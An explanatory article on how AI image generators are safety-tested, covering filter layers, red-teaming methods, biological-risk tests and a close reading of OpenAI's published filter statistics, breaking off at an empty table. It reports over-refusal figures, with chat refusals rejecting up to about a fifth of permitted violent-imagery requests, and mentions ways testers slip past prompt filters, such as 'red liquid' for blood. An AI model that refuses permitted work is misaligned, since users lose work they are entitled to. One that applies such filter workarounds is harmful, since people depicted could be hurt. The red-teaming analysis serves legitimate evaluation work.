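# Safety testing and provenance marking of AI image generators

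## What image generators do and what their safety reports contain

An AI image generator is a program that creates a picture from a written request, called a prompt, or alters a picture the user supplies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were creating 4 billion images a week with its tools alone by November 2026. Most of these images are posters, product shots and portraits in odd costumes. The same programs can also make a sexual picture of a real person, a news photograph of something that never happened, or a labelled diagram for a weapon. Developers therefore add filters to their generators, try to bypass them before release, and publish reports on the results.

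### From prompt to picture

Many of the best-known generators of the early 2020s were diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to each image in a huge captioned collection until only static is left, and train a neural network to estimate which part of a noisy picture is noise, given the picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and repeatedly subtracts a little of the estimated noise, using the prompt to steer each step toward an image that fits the words. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes video generation as starting the same way, from a clip that looks like static.

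DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, was a diffusion model that people used through a chatbot. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the user talked to ChatGPT, whose language model wrote a fuller prompt for a separate image model. The image model worked from that prompt, not from the conversation.

In March 2025 OpenAI stopped having ChatGPT hand image requests to a separate generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes "4o image generation" as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time and predicts each piece from everything that came before, which is also how chatbots write text. When the picture is part of the same sequence as the chat, earlier messages, uploaded photographs and the model's general knowledge can all shape it. This helps the model follow long instructions and produce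 legible lettering, but it also created some of the new risk, because the model can use the same skill to label a weapons schematic. OpenAI does not name the generation method in the system cards for its next generators, Images 2.0 and 2.5.

### Editing uploaded photographs

A generator that takes only text has to have learned what a person looks like before it can depict them. In practice that mostly means famous people, and a developer can protect many of them by working on names. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT strip the names of public figures out of prompts. (This was leaky. An early version sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had named.)

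Uploads remove the limit because the user supplies the face, which can belong to a neighbour or a classmate, and no list of names can cover every private person. Users could already upload images to OpenAI's 2022 generator, whose *DALL·E 2* page mentions filters on them. In 2025, 4o image generation added the ability to take one or several pictures, follow detailed instructions about them, and return something that could pass for a photograph.

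Image generators have kept getting better at reproducing real people's faces because customers want it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised that people in reference photos now come out more recognisable and that edits hold up over many rounds. The product's safety report, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, warns that the added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated images of real people, places or events. A model uses the same skill to keep a face recognisable in an edited holiday picture as in a deepfake. A developer can't train the model to be worse at deepfakes without also making it worse at ordinary edits, so preventing misuse depends mostly on the checks around the model.

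### One request through the safeguards

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and types "remove the clothes". If the photograph shows a chair covered in laundry, the request is harmless. If it shows a coworker, the user is asking for a non-consensual intimate image, which is a sexual or nude picture of a real person made without that person's consent. OpenAI's reports describe a series of safeguards that such a request has to pass.

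The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. Developers run classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, over the training images and discard the worst, so that the model learns less about how to draw them. Bouchard (2022) recounts in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* that OpenAI removed violent and sexual images, reweighted the remainder because the filtering had shifted the mix of people shown, and deleted near-duplicates to reduce memorisation. Women were over-represented among the sexual images that the filters caught, so broad filtering made the model less likely to draw women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic material, but early versions could still produce what the company calls racy content. Because data filtering happens before any request exists, it cannot distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

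Next comes the chat model, which can decline to call the image generator. It can use the whole conversation, including an earlier message saying that the coworker must never find out. But refusals at this stage rely on a prediction of what the image will show, and in OpenAI's 2025 tests, turning them on stopped more violating images but also rejected more permitted requests. The model can also change the request instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that the product's "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before drawing, is trained to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, so it might show the coworker fully dressed. An outside evaluation, *A Safety Report*, found similar quiet rewriting in Google's Nano Banana Pro. It contrasted this with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which blocks a request or, when a user gets past the filter, tends to return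 something highly toxic.

A prompt filter checks the wording of a request. DALL·E 3 used text classifiers and lists of banned terms; by Images 2.5, a language model was checking each request against the policy. The wording of a prompt is a poor predictor of the image it produces. Testers of DALL·E 3 got around the text checks with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. A prompt about somebody enjoying a leisurely picnic occasionally produced a suggestive image, while some prompts that the text classifier had flagged produced harmless ones. In the invented case, the filter has three words to check, and they are ambiguous.

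The check on uploaded images has the opposite gap, because it examines the image without the prompt. It can match a file against known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or estimate whether a photograph shows a child, and OpenAI's 2025 system did both. The coworker's photograph passes because it is an ordinary photograph, objectionable only in combination with the prompt. The OpenAI card for Images 2.5 accordingly lists a combined analysis of the prompt and uploaded image, aimed at malicious edits, which the 2.0 card did not list as a separate layer. This analysis is the first point at which the system can reliably treat the two photographs differently, unless the chat model has already done so.

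If those safeguards all fail, the generator makes the picture, and an output filter checks it before the user gets it. Since 2025 OpenAI has used a reasoning model that takes in text and images and applies the written content policy. Because the filter checks the finished picture, clever wording helps the user much less. Output filters still make mistakes. DALL·E 3's output classifier at first caught only 1 of 64 violating images in a hard test set, many of which had just a small offensive patch. It caught 50 after OpenAI cleaned up the training data, added harmless pictures with offensive patches pasted in, and checked several crops of each image.

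Output filters also wrongly block some images. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complained that a request for two goth aerobics instructors in leotards was blocked. The error message listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", although the developer said ChatGPT always accepted such requests.

No filter can tell from an image whether the person shown consented to it, and filters cannot always recognise cruelty. OpenAI's 4o report acknowledges that users may find ways to bully someone that only the target would notice, and it directs people to a reporting form.

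The last safeguard is account review, in which automated systems and human reviewers check past conversations for patterns that a single request would not reveal. This can stop a user from making more images, but it does not affect images already saved elsewhere. The 2026 cards describe account review most fully for biological weapons, where OpenAI suspends some accounts that show continuing misuse. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would warn people who try to find CSAM and pause their accounts for 24 hours, with account closure or a report to the authorities possible for repeat violations (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026).

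### Recall, precision and over-refusal

Each of these filters can fail by letting a bad image through or by blocking a good one, and the reports give a separate measure for each kind of failure. Suppose that, without filters, 100 requests would produce 100 images, of which 20 would break the developer's policy and 80 would not. The filters block 24 of these images, 18 that break the policy and 6 that don't.

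- Recall is the share of violating images that the filters catch: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of blocked images that deserved it: 18 of 24, or 75%.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the system turns away: 6 of 80, or 7.5%.

A filter that blocks everything has 100% recall but is useless, so safety reports need to give an over-refusal figure alongside recall.

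The developer in this example could also truthfully report that 98 of the 100 requests ended safely, since only two violating images reached a user. This figure is higher than 90% because its denominator includes all the requests, most of which were never going to produce a violating image. OpenAI's reports contain both kinds of figure. The 4o report has a "not_unsafe" score for whether the system avoided violating output. The Images 2.0 card gives the share of safe outputs and a recall figure, which counts a violating image as caught if either the prompt check or the image check flagged it.

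Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common bad requests are. Suppose only 2 of the 100 images break the policy, and the filters make errors at the same rates as before. They catch about 2 and wrongly block about 7, so precision drops from 75% to roughly 20%. A precision figure from a test full of forbidden requests therefore doesn't carry over to everyday use.

### System cards and model cards

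The reports are called either model cards or system cards. A model card describes one trained model. For example, OpenAI's (2026) model card for a classifier that detects CSAM, published on November 16, covers the classifier's architecture and training data, its performance in tests and in live use, its results across demographic groups, its intended uses and its known limitations. A system card covers a whole product, including the chat model and the filters. For an image generator, the system card is more useful because most of the safeguards that the coworker request had to pass are outside the image model.

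OpenAI's series began with DALL·E 2, which the company started showing to a small group of trusted users in April 2022. The accompanying document was titled "Risks and Limitations", and the DALL·E 3 card later called it a system card. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes its admission that even a harmless preview might spur others to invest in the technology. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) put the total at only 3 million images after about a month. The DALL·E 3 card followed on October 3, 2023, and the report on 4o image generation on March 25, 2025, as an addendum to the GPT-4o card. The pace picked up in 2026, when OpenAI published the Images 2.0 card on April 21 and the 2.5 card on September 8, and launched Images 2.6 on November 4. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for 2.6, covering capabilities, evaluations, safeguards and image provenance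 (information on where a picture came from).

Developers write these cards themselves, typically for the day of launch; the 2.5 card has the same date as the product announcement. For the 2.5 tests, OpenAI wrote the policy that defines a violation, designed the prompts, ran the automated evaluation and decided which numbers to publish. For the 4o report, OpenAI also brought in external red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system break its rules, though the report notes that taking part does not mean they endorse the company's plans.

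The cards are still useful, because a self-written report that includes numbers gives outsiders something to check. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the classifier's card as a rare move in a field where platforms had depended on a few opaque tools.

A reader who opens one of these reports should bring five questions.

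1. What did the testers try? Results from prompts written to provoke violations say little about how often ordinary users meet a bad image, and OpenAI attaches that warning to its own figures.
2. What got through? The number to look for is violating images that reached the user, together with the harmless requests that the filters refused along the way.
3. Whom may the system depict? Public figures, private people in uploaded photographs and children can each fall under different rules, and the rules have changed from one product to the next.
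4. How does the system portray people when the prompt leaves it open? "A doctor" specifies no sex, race or skin tone, so the generator's defaults fill them in.
5. How does the developer mark the images as AI-made? OpenAI's 2.5 card names two methods, signed metadata under the C2PA standard and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID.

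## Red-teaming before release

A developer has to repeat its red-teaming for every new image generator, because a test set written for the old model contains no attacks on abilities that the old model lacked. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. List what the new model can do that the old one could not.
2. For each new ability, work out who could suffer from it and how.
3. Write a policy that separates permitted images from forbidden ones.
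4. Recruit testers and let them attack the system.
5. Collect the failures, then repair the safeguards or amend the policy.
6. Turn the attacks into a test that the developer can repeat after every change.

OpenAI tested 4o image generation with prompts from three sources, according to its March 2025 report.

### From new abilities to a policy

OpenAI listed three new abilities for 4o: transforming uploaded pictures, photorealism and following detailed instructions. It warned that these could create risks alone or together. A tester who tries uploads only with cartoons, and photorealism only with invented people, would miss any risks from combining the two.

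The white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests tying each area of testing to the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For photo editing, one answer might be a faked picture of a tenant standing in a wrecked flat, made by a landlord who has the tenant's profile photo. To test for this, the testers need an interface that accepts uploads, and at least one of them should know how people use photographs in disputes. OpenAI wanted testers with experience of misinformation and of bias in images for DALL·E 3, whereas for GPT-4, a language model, it gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity.

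The policy has to be set before testing starts, because testers need to know what counts as a failure. OpenAI's rules for 4o depended heavily on context. They generally allowed violence in art and fiction but not photorealistic gore in certain contexts, and they allowed hateful symbols in a critical or educational setting but not in praise of an extremist cause. The company admitted that some distinctions, such as the one between bullying and self-deprecating humour, are hard to make.

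Testers also find behavior that no rule covers. When outsiders tested GPT-4o's speech features, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues describe sorting the results of a campaign by whether an existing policy applies, and then deciding whether to write a new one.

### The three test sources for 4o

OpenAI first tested the model internally to learn what it could do and where outsiders should look. It then brought in vetted testers from its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts, and from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI gave them priority topics and let them invent their own ways around the safeguards. Afterwards, it turned thousands of the testers' conversations into an automated evaluation. OpenAI ran the safeguards on the recorded attacks, and an automated grader checked for forbidden images and for refusals of permitted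 requests.

Reusing a tester's recorded prompts saves a lot of labour. However, a live tester will try something new when an attempt fails, while the recording contains only what the tester typed to an earlier version of the system. A better score on the recorded set may therefore mean only that the developer has fixed the weaknesses those prompts exposed. In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI accordingly limits its findings to "a fixed adversarial test set".

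Testing models on the same prompts makes comparisons possible. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, but studies may use different attacks or judges, or one may count a single try while another keeps the best of many. They liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. OpenAI avoided this problem when it compared the Images 2.5 models with Images 2.0 by running the same prompts through both, though this wouldn't support a comparison with another company's published figure.

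The second source for 4o was a set of thousands of synthetic conversations, with and without uploaded images, that OpenAI generated from its written policy to test each part of it. These covered areas that the human testers had barely touched. The human set had only 25 examples involving instructions for illicit activities, few enough that a single failure moves the result by four percentage points, while the synthetic set had 309. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the human set had 1,266 examples and the synthetic set 1,627.

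Conversations generated from the policy can only test what the policy covers. OpenAI found similar scores on the human and synthetic sets, which made it more confident that its policies were working consistently. That seems fair, but OpenAI graded both sets against the same policy, so a harm the policy omits would not have counted as a failure in either.

The third source was a set of prompts meant to resemble real use. Attack prompts are a poor guide to how often a system refuses harmless requests. With all safeguards on, the system refused under 1% of permitted requests in the realistic set, compared with about 14% in the human testers' set. But the realistic prompts were text only, so they could not test the editing of uploaded photographs, which was the first new ability on OpenAI's list. OpenAI also doesn't explain where the prompts came from. It chose examples from across its safety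 categories, so the set was probably not a random sample of what people ask for.

### Choosing the testers

A developer's own staff can start testing early, while the model is still changing every week, and can see material that the company won't or legally can't show outsiders. Ahmad and colleagues recommend outside testers because they bring knowledge the company lacks, such as regional politics or medicine, and because their independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. Working with outsiders takes time and money. They may also learn attack methods that the company would rather keep secret, or use their early access to get ahead in their own research or business. Their independence is also limited if the developer picks the testers, sets the topics and decides what to publish.

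OpenAI seems to rely less on outside testers for its image models than it used to, or at least it has stopped describing them in what it publishes. In the 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, it reports automated evaluations on prompts it designed and mentions no outside red team. It names only one role, a bioweapons expert, and does not give the expert's employer.

How testers judge an image depends on who they are, much more for some harms than for others. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition in which 214 people tried prompts on DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and 88 of them submitted images they considered harmful. Five professional safety raters then judged each submission. A majority of raters agreed on 769 of the 821 submissions that participants had labelled as sexually explicit, but on only 3 of the 407 that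 participants had labelled as stereotypes or bias.

The researchers suspect that people's backgrounds shape what they recognise as a stereotype, so the participants may not have been oversensitive. They concede that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

A later study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), gives that suspicion some support. The researchers showed 1,000 prompt-image pairs from the competition's expanded dataset to 637 people, recruited evenly from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked pairs that divided earlier raters. Trained policy raters and two automated classifiers all missed many of the bias cases that the diverse group considered harmful, and generally did better on explicit images.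 In simulations, five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each flag 24 to 28 of the 450 bias pairs that a panel of everybody else would pass.

The gaps between individuals were small. The probability that a woman, rather than a man, would give the higher harm score was only 0.55. Rastogi and colleagues also had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they can't separate the effect of policy training from that of background. The evidence suggests that a developer can use a small trained team for most nudity testing, but needs a varied group for stereotypes, both to write the prompts and to judge the images. If the group only writes the prompts, the graders will reject failures that the testers report.

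### People, machines and instructions

The main argument for automated testing is volume. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) gave four language models 1,000 human-written prompts from the same competition and seven attack styles that people had used. The models produced 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours of computing, whereas the originals had taken months to collect. The number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535, but this increase is less impressive given that the new set was about 28 times larger and one of the seven styles was to swap in other places.

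The new prompts did better than the human prompts on one detector and worse on another. A nudity detector flagged 31% of the images they produced, against 41% for the human prompts, while a second filter for sexual content flagged 36% against 15%. Prompts that the models wrote without any human example had the highest rate on the first detector, at 51%, and the lowest on the second, at under 2%. The researchers read this as a sign that such prompts are narrow. It may equally be a sign that the two detectors have different criteria for sexual images, in which case the measured success of an automated red team will depend on which detector is used.

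Existing automated testers also mostly work in text alone, so they miss harm that appears only in the image, according to *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026). OpenAI's early automated test for DALL·E 3 had a similar gap. As Ahmad and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 produced more prompts from those the human testers had written. Before any image was generated, a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the chat model had refused or sufficiently rewritten each forbidden request.

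People still seem to be better than automated tools at finding new kinds of failure. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared the two on a set of hacking challenges and found that automation generally did better on tasks that called for systematic search, while people sometimes did better on tasks that called for a new idea. It therefore makes sense for people to explore first and for automated tools to then generate more cases like the ones they find, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3.

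Both kinds of tester depend on instructions, which may be part of the reason when a red team finds little. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five text models, changing only the instructions given to the attacking model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. The examples and definitions were tied to particular templates, so something else in those templates may explain part of the difference, and nobody has repeated the experiment with human testers or image generators. The evidence for the effect of the named risk area is stronger because the researchers assigned it themselves. Changing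 it shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

### The bare model or the whole product

A developer can let testers attack the model alone, before adding any safeguards, or the finished product with every filter running. Testing the bare model shows how harmful its outputs could be if the filters fail, and it can happen early enough to influence the filters' design. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early versions are harder to use and may not show everything the final model can do. Some findings will also be out of date by launch.

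Testing the product shows what a user can actually get from it, which is what matters to the public. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's practice, treats attacks on the complete system as the core of red-teaming. For an image generator, the complete system includes the chat model, which may rewrite a request, and the upload check, which may block it. Testing is most realistic after launch, when account enforcement is running, but by then any failure has already reached users.

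OpenAI's staff assessed the raw 4o model, and outside testers then attacked its safeguards. OpenAI published scores only for the safeguarded system, so a reader can't tell how much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the filters.

### Testing for biological risk

A diagram of how to make a toxin may look inoffensive, but what someone could learn from it is dangerous. OpenAI therefore tests for this risk separately under its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card. For 4o image generation, OpenAI ran no new tests of this kind and relied on its earlier tests of GPT-4o.

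Images 2.0 was better at dense text and knew more about the world, so it could make more useful infographics, including harmful ones. OpenAI wrote prompts to elicit images that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the images accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it uses for a model with High capability in biology. It wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy and had its safety reasoning model check every input and output against it.

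OpenAI then tested that checker on 772 images in the risk category. It reports that the checker's recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar text systems, but gives neither figure.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI instead adapted tests written for language models. It told the image model to draw a picture showing its working and a final answer, then graded only the answer, using the original test's criteria. Neither of the two 2.5 models crossed the High threshold in biology, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. The models also didn't cross the threshold in cybersecurity, a category OpenAI had excluded when it assessed Images 2.0, reasoning that an image model can't write and run code.

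The two results do not show that risk fell from April to September, because they measured different things. In April, the expert judged whether a beginner could use the infographics. The September test measured whether the model could answer hard questions correctly while drawing. That test is easier to repeat and to compare with language models, and it doesn't depend on one person's opinion. However, a model could fail it by garbling its lettering or running out of room for its working. The test also doesn't measure how clearly a model can draw a laboratory procedure, which is what an image generator adds to a chatbot's explanation. OpenAI does not report repeating the expert review for Images 2.5, so the April finding still stands, and OpenAI was right to keep the safeguards.

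For the April test, OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the test used, how many images were worrying, or what the expert compared them with. The comparison matters because an accurate infographic helps a novice less if the same information is on the first page of a web search.

### How weak red-teaming shows in a report

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Readers can judge the tests only if the developer describes them in enough detail. In the 4o report, OpenAI says where the testers came from and gives the number of examples for several risk areas. It does not say how many testers there were, how long they worked, which languages they used or what their instructions were beyond a list of priority topics.

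These details affect what the scores mean. A developer could write "we worked with external red-teamers" whether it used a hundred testers for a month in twelve languages or five for an afternoon in English. Testers often miss bugs when there are few of them or their access is limited, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that unless the testers' qualifications are reported, readers can't judge whether they had the skills to evaluate the system thoroughly. OpenAI did better in its *GPT-4o System Card*, which listed the testers' fields of expertise and described versions of the model that they tried.

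The number of participants in a red-teaming exercise can be misleading, because one person may do much of the testing. In the public competition, one participant tried about 7,161 prompts and contributed roughly 37% of all submissions. Quaye and colleagues disclosed this and gave that person less weight in the analysis. They also published an estimate of where participants lived, with 57.5% in North America and almost nobody in Africa, which helps readers judge which stereotypes the exercise was likely to miss.

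The most useful thing developers can publish is a description of a failure and how they responded to it. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3's output classifier, with results from before and after the repairs. Its 4o report gives the safeguards' scores on the testers' conversations but doesn't describe any attack that worked, even in general terms, or any change OpenAI made as a result.

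## Measuring what the filters catch

OpenAI has published filter results for 4o image generation, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, each in a different format. The overall safety scores range from about 93% to just over 99%. A generator can score 99% because it rarely makes violating images, or because it often makes them and its filters catch them. To tell which, a reader needs to know how many violating images the generator made, how many of those the filters stopped, and how many permitted requests the system refused. OpenAI doesn't give all three numbers for any of these products.

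### What chat refusals cost in the 4o tests

For 4o, OpenAI ran each set of test prompts through two versions of its safeguards. One had only the filters on prompts and finished images, and the other also let the chat model refuse to call the image generator.

| Test prompts | Safeguards | No violating output | Permitted requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers' attacks | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
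| Human testers' attacks | Filters and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic prompts | Filters and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the human testers' attacks, chat refusals cut unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The trade-off was worse on the synthetic conversations, where unsafe results fell by 0.6 percentage points and wrong refusals rose by 6.9.

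Most of the change came from violent, abusive or hateful imagery. In that category, chat refusals cut the unsafe results from human attacks from 8.6% to 4.8%, but wrong refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. The changes were much smaller for erotic content, where unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and wrong refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's violence policy may explain the difference, since it depends so much on context. A request for a wounded soldier on a battlefield could lead to a permitted painting or to forbidden photorealistic gore, and the chat model has to accept or refuse the request before there is an image to check.

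Whether the extra refusals were worthwhile depends on what they prevented. Someone who is wrongly refused usually has to spend a minute rewording the prompt, while a violating image might be anything from mildly tasteless to ruinous for the person shown. OpenAI's scores weight every violating image equally, so they aren't enough to determine whether the extra refusals were worthwhile.

With all safeguards on, 6.8% of the results from realistic prompts were unsafe, more than twice the rate for prompts that people had written specifically to beat the system. One would expect the opposite, but OpenAI doesn't comment on the difference or give the size of the realistic set. The set probably wasn't a random sample, so it may contain unusually many borderline requests. Or OpenAI may have calculated the score only on requests that broke the policy. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that about 7%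 of the images people made with ChatGPT in 2025 broke the rules.

The scores also aren't simple pass rates over all the examples. For instructions for illicit activities, OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.999 on 25 human-written examples. If each example passes or fails once, that score isn't possible, because 25 passes give 1.000 and 24 give 0.960. Similarly, the score of 0.971 for erotic content falls between the scores for 353 passes out of 364 (0.970) and 354 passes (0.973). OpenAI may have run each example many times, or averaged the grader's confidence instead of counting passes and failures. For erotic content, it may also have scored only some of the examples. Without knowing the method, a reader can't convert the scores back into numbers of images or work out how uncertain they are.

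### Two ways to reach 99% in Images 2.0

The card for Images 2.0 is easier to work with because it includes counts. OpenAI generated an image for every test prompt, used a grader to identify the violating images, and checked whether each filter would have caught them. It did this for the standard mode and for thinking mode, which tries to make forbidden requests safe.

Since both filters faced the same images, simple subtraction shows how far their catches overlap:

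| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Both filters caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the output filter caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt filter caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither filter caught | 27 | 58 |
| Recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters missed one violating image in 25 in standard mode and one in eight in thinking mode, yet the safe-output figures are almost identical. The reason is that safe output depends on two things multiplied together:

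unsafe output = share of images that violate policy × share of violating images that the filters miss

In standard mode, the model makes violating images in 22.0% of attempts and the filters miss 3.9% of those images, so about 0.87% of attempts yield a violating image that gets through. In thinking mode, the rates are 6.7% and 12.5%, which gives about 0.84%. The results are nearly equal because thinking mode makes fewer than a third as many violating images per attempt, but its filters miss about three times the share. Without filters, thinking mode would have scored 93.3% for safe output on this test, and standard mode 78.0%.

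Recall may be lower in thinking mode because the violating images are harder to catch, rather than because the filters work worse. If the model rewrites the obviously forbidden requests, the violating images that remain will tend to be the subtle ones. The prompt filter caught 77.2% of the violating images in standard mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode, as one would expect if most of the remaining violating images came from innocent-looking prompts.

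Still, thinking mode depends heavily on the rewriting. Suppose a user found a way to switch it off, so that violating images became as common as in standard mode. If the filters went on missing 12.5% of them, unsafe output would more than triple, to about 2.8%. (They would probably miss a smaller share, since the easy cases would come back too.)

A second filter is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. In standard mode, the prompt filter caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the output filter missed. This 69% is a little below the prompt filter's overall rate of 77%, so the two filters miss some of the same images. In thinking mode, the prompt filter caught 49 of the 107 that the output filter missed, or 46%, which is close to its overall rate of 48%. The prompt filter is the weaker of the two, but it still adds a lot. Without it, unsafe output in standard mode would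 have been 2.8% instead of 0.87%.

The thinking-mode results are less certain than the larger number of images suggests. OpenAI got too few violating images from its first run of 3,112 prompts, so it ran the same prompts again until it had 6,944 images. The repeats added no new kinds of attack, and a prompt that gets past the filters every time adds several misses to the count. If every image were independent, the 95% range for recall would be roughly 84% to 90% in thinking mode and 94% to 97% in standard mode. The true range for thinking mode is wider, though the gap between the modes is probably too big to be luck.

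### What ten judgements can fix

All these figures depend on the grader, because an image counts as violating only if the grader labels it as violating. For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran the grader with high reasoning effort and took the consensus of ten judgements on each image. OpenAI doesn't define "consensus", which could mean a bare majority, all ten, or something in between.

Repeating a judgement works well against random error. If a single judgement is wrong 10% of the time, purely by chance, the probability that six or more out of ten are wrong is about 1 in 7,000.

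Repeating the judgement ten times doesn't correct errors that all ten judgements share. If the grader doesn't recognise a certain number as a neo-Nazi code, it will pass a poster with that number all ten times. The filters may well have the same gap, particularly if OpenAI trained them on similar material and they apply the same policy. If both the grader and the filters overlook an image, it isn't counted as violating, so the results don't show it as a miss.

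This can make the results look considerably better than they are. If the standard-mode test had contained another 100 violating images that neither the grader nor the filters recognised, true recall would have been 658 out of 785, or 84%, and safe output would have been 96%. OpenAI would still have reported 96.1% recall and 99.1% safe output.

Errors in the other direction, where the grader marks harmless images as violations, make the filters look worse than they are. The grader passed 2,427 of the standard-mode images. If it wrongly marked a number of harmless images equal to 1% of that number, there would be about 24 false violations, compared with a published total of only 27 misses. Any of those images that a filter correctly let through would be counted as a miss.

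A developer can estimate both kinds of error by having people label a random sample of the images, including some that the grader passed, and can then publish how often they agree with the grader. The choice of people would matter, given how differently the raters in Rastogi and colleagues' study judged stereotypes. OpenAI gives no such figure for Images 2.0 or Images 2.5, although it warns in the 2.5 card that the automated labels may contain errors.

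### Images 2.5 and the moving baseline

Images 2.5 comes in two models. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Flare is the default for most applications, and Sunburst is slower but more precise. OpenAI ran both through the same adversarial prompts as Images 2.0, which served as the baseline:

| Model | Safe image generated | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
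| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

On the September test, the rate of unsafe output was 1.09% for Sunburst, down from 1.64% for Images 2.0. The Images 2.0 figure is surprising because the product's own card had implied a rate of 0.87% in April. Comparing Sunburst's September result with that April figure would wrongly suggest that unsafe output had risen.

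OpenAI doesn't mention the discrepancy or state how many prompts it used in September. The percentages fit April's total of 3,112, with 34 failures for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0, but some other totals fit too. If the total was 3,112, Images 2.0 went from 27 failures in April to 51 in September. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so OpenAI probably changed something between the two tests, such as the prompts, the grader, the policy or the filters. Since a reader can't tell which, figures from different cards aren't comparable, even for the same product.

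In the September test, the two new models seem to have improved in different ways. Adding the blocked and shown columns gives a rough violation rate for each model, and dividing the shown column by that sum gives the share of violating images that the filters missed. Images 2.0 had a violation rate of 24.7%, and the filters missed 6.6% of its violating images. Flare had a lower violation rate (20.6%), but the filters missed about the same share (6.8%). Sunburst's violation rate was 23.0%, and the filters missed only 4.7%, so most of its apparent gain came from better filtering.

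That calculation assumes that every block was correct. OpenAI labels the column "Unsafe Generation Blocked" but defines it as prompts that the safeguards blocked so that no image appeared, which may include prompts that would have produced harmless pictures. OpenAI also marks higher numbers in the column as better, which is misleading. Sunburst's blocked share is lower than Images 2.0's by a statistically significant margin, but only because Sunburst made more safe pictures and left less to block.

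### What a few failures can show

OpenAI breaks the 2.5 results down by policy area but gives only percentages. In most areas, these imply a likely number of prompts. The violating-image rates for sexual content are 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%, which match 1, 2 and 4 failures out of 193. For extremism, the only rates are zero and 2.56%, which matches 1 failure out of 39. The other two columns also fit these totals. OpenAI did not publish the counts below. They are the smallest that fit the percentages, though multiples such as 386 and 78 would fit too.

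| Policy area | Prompts | Blocked, Sunburst | Violating images shown, Sunburst | Violating images shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
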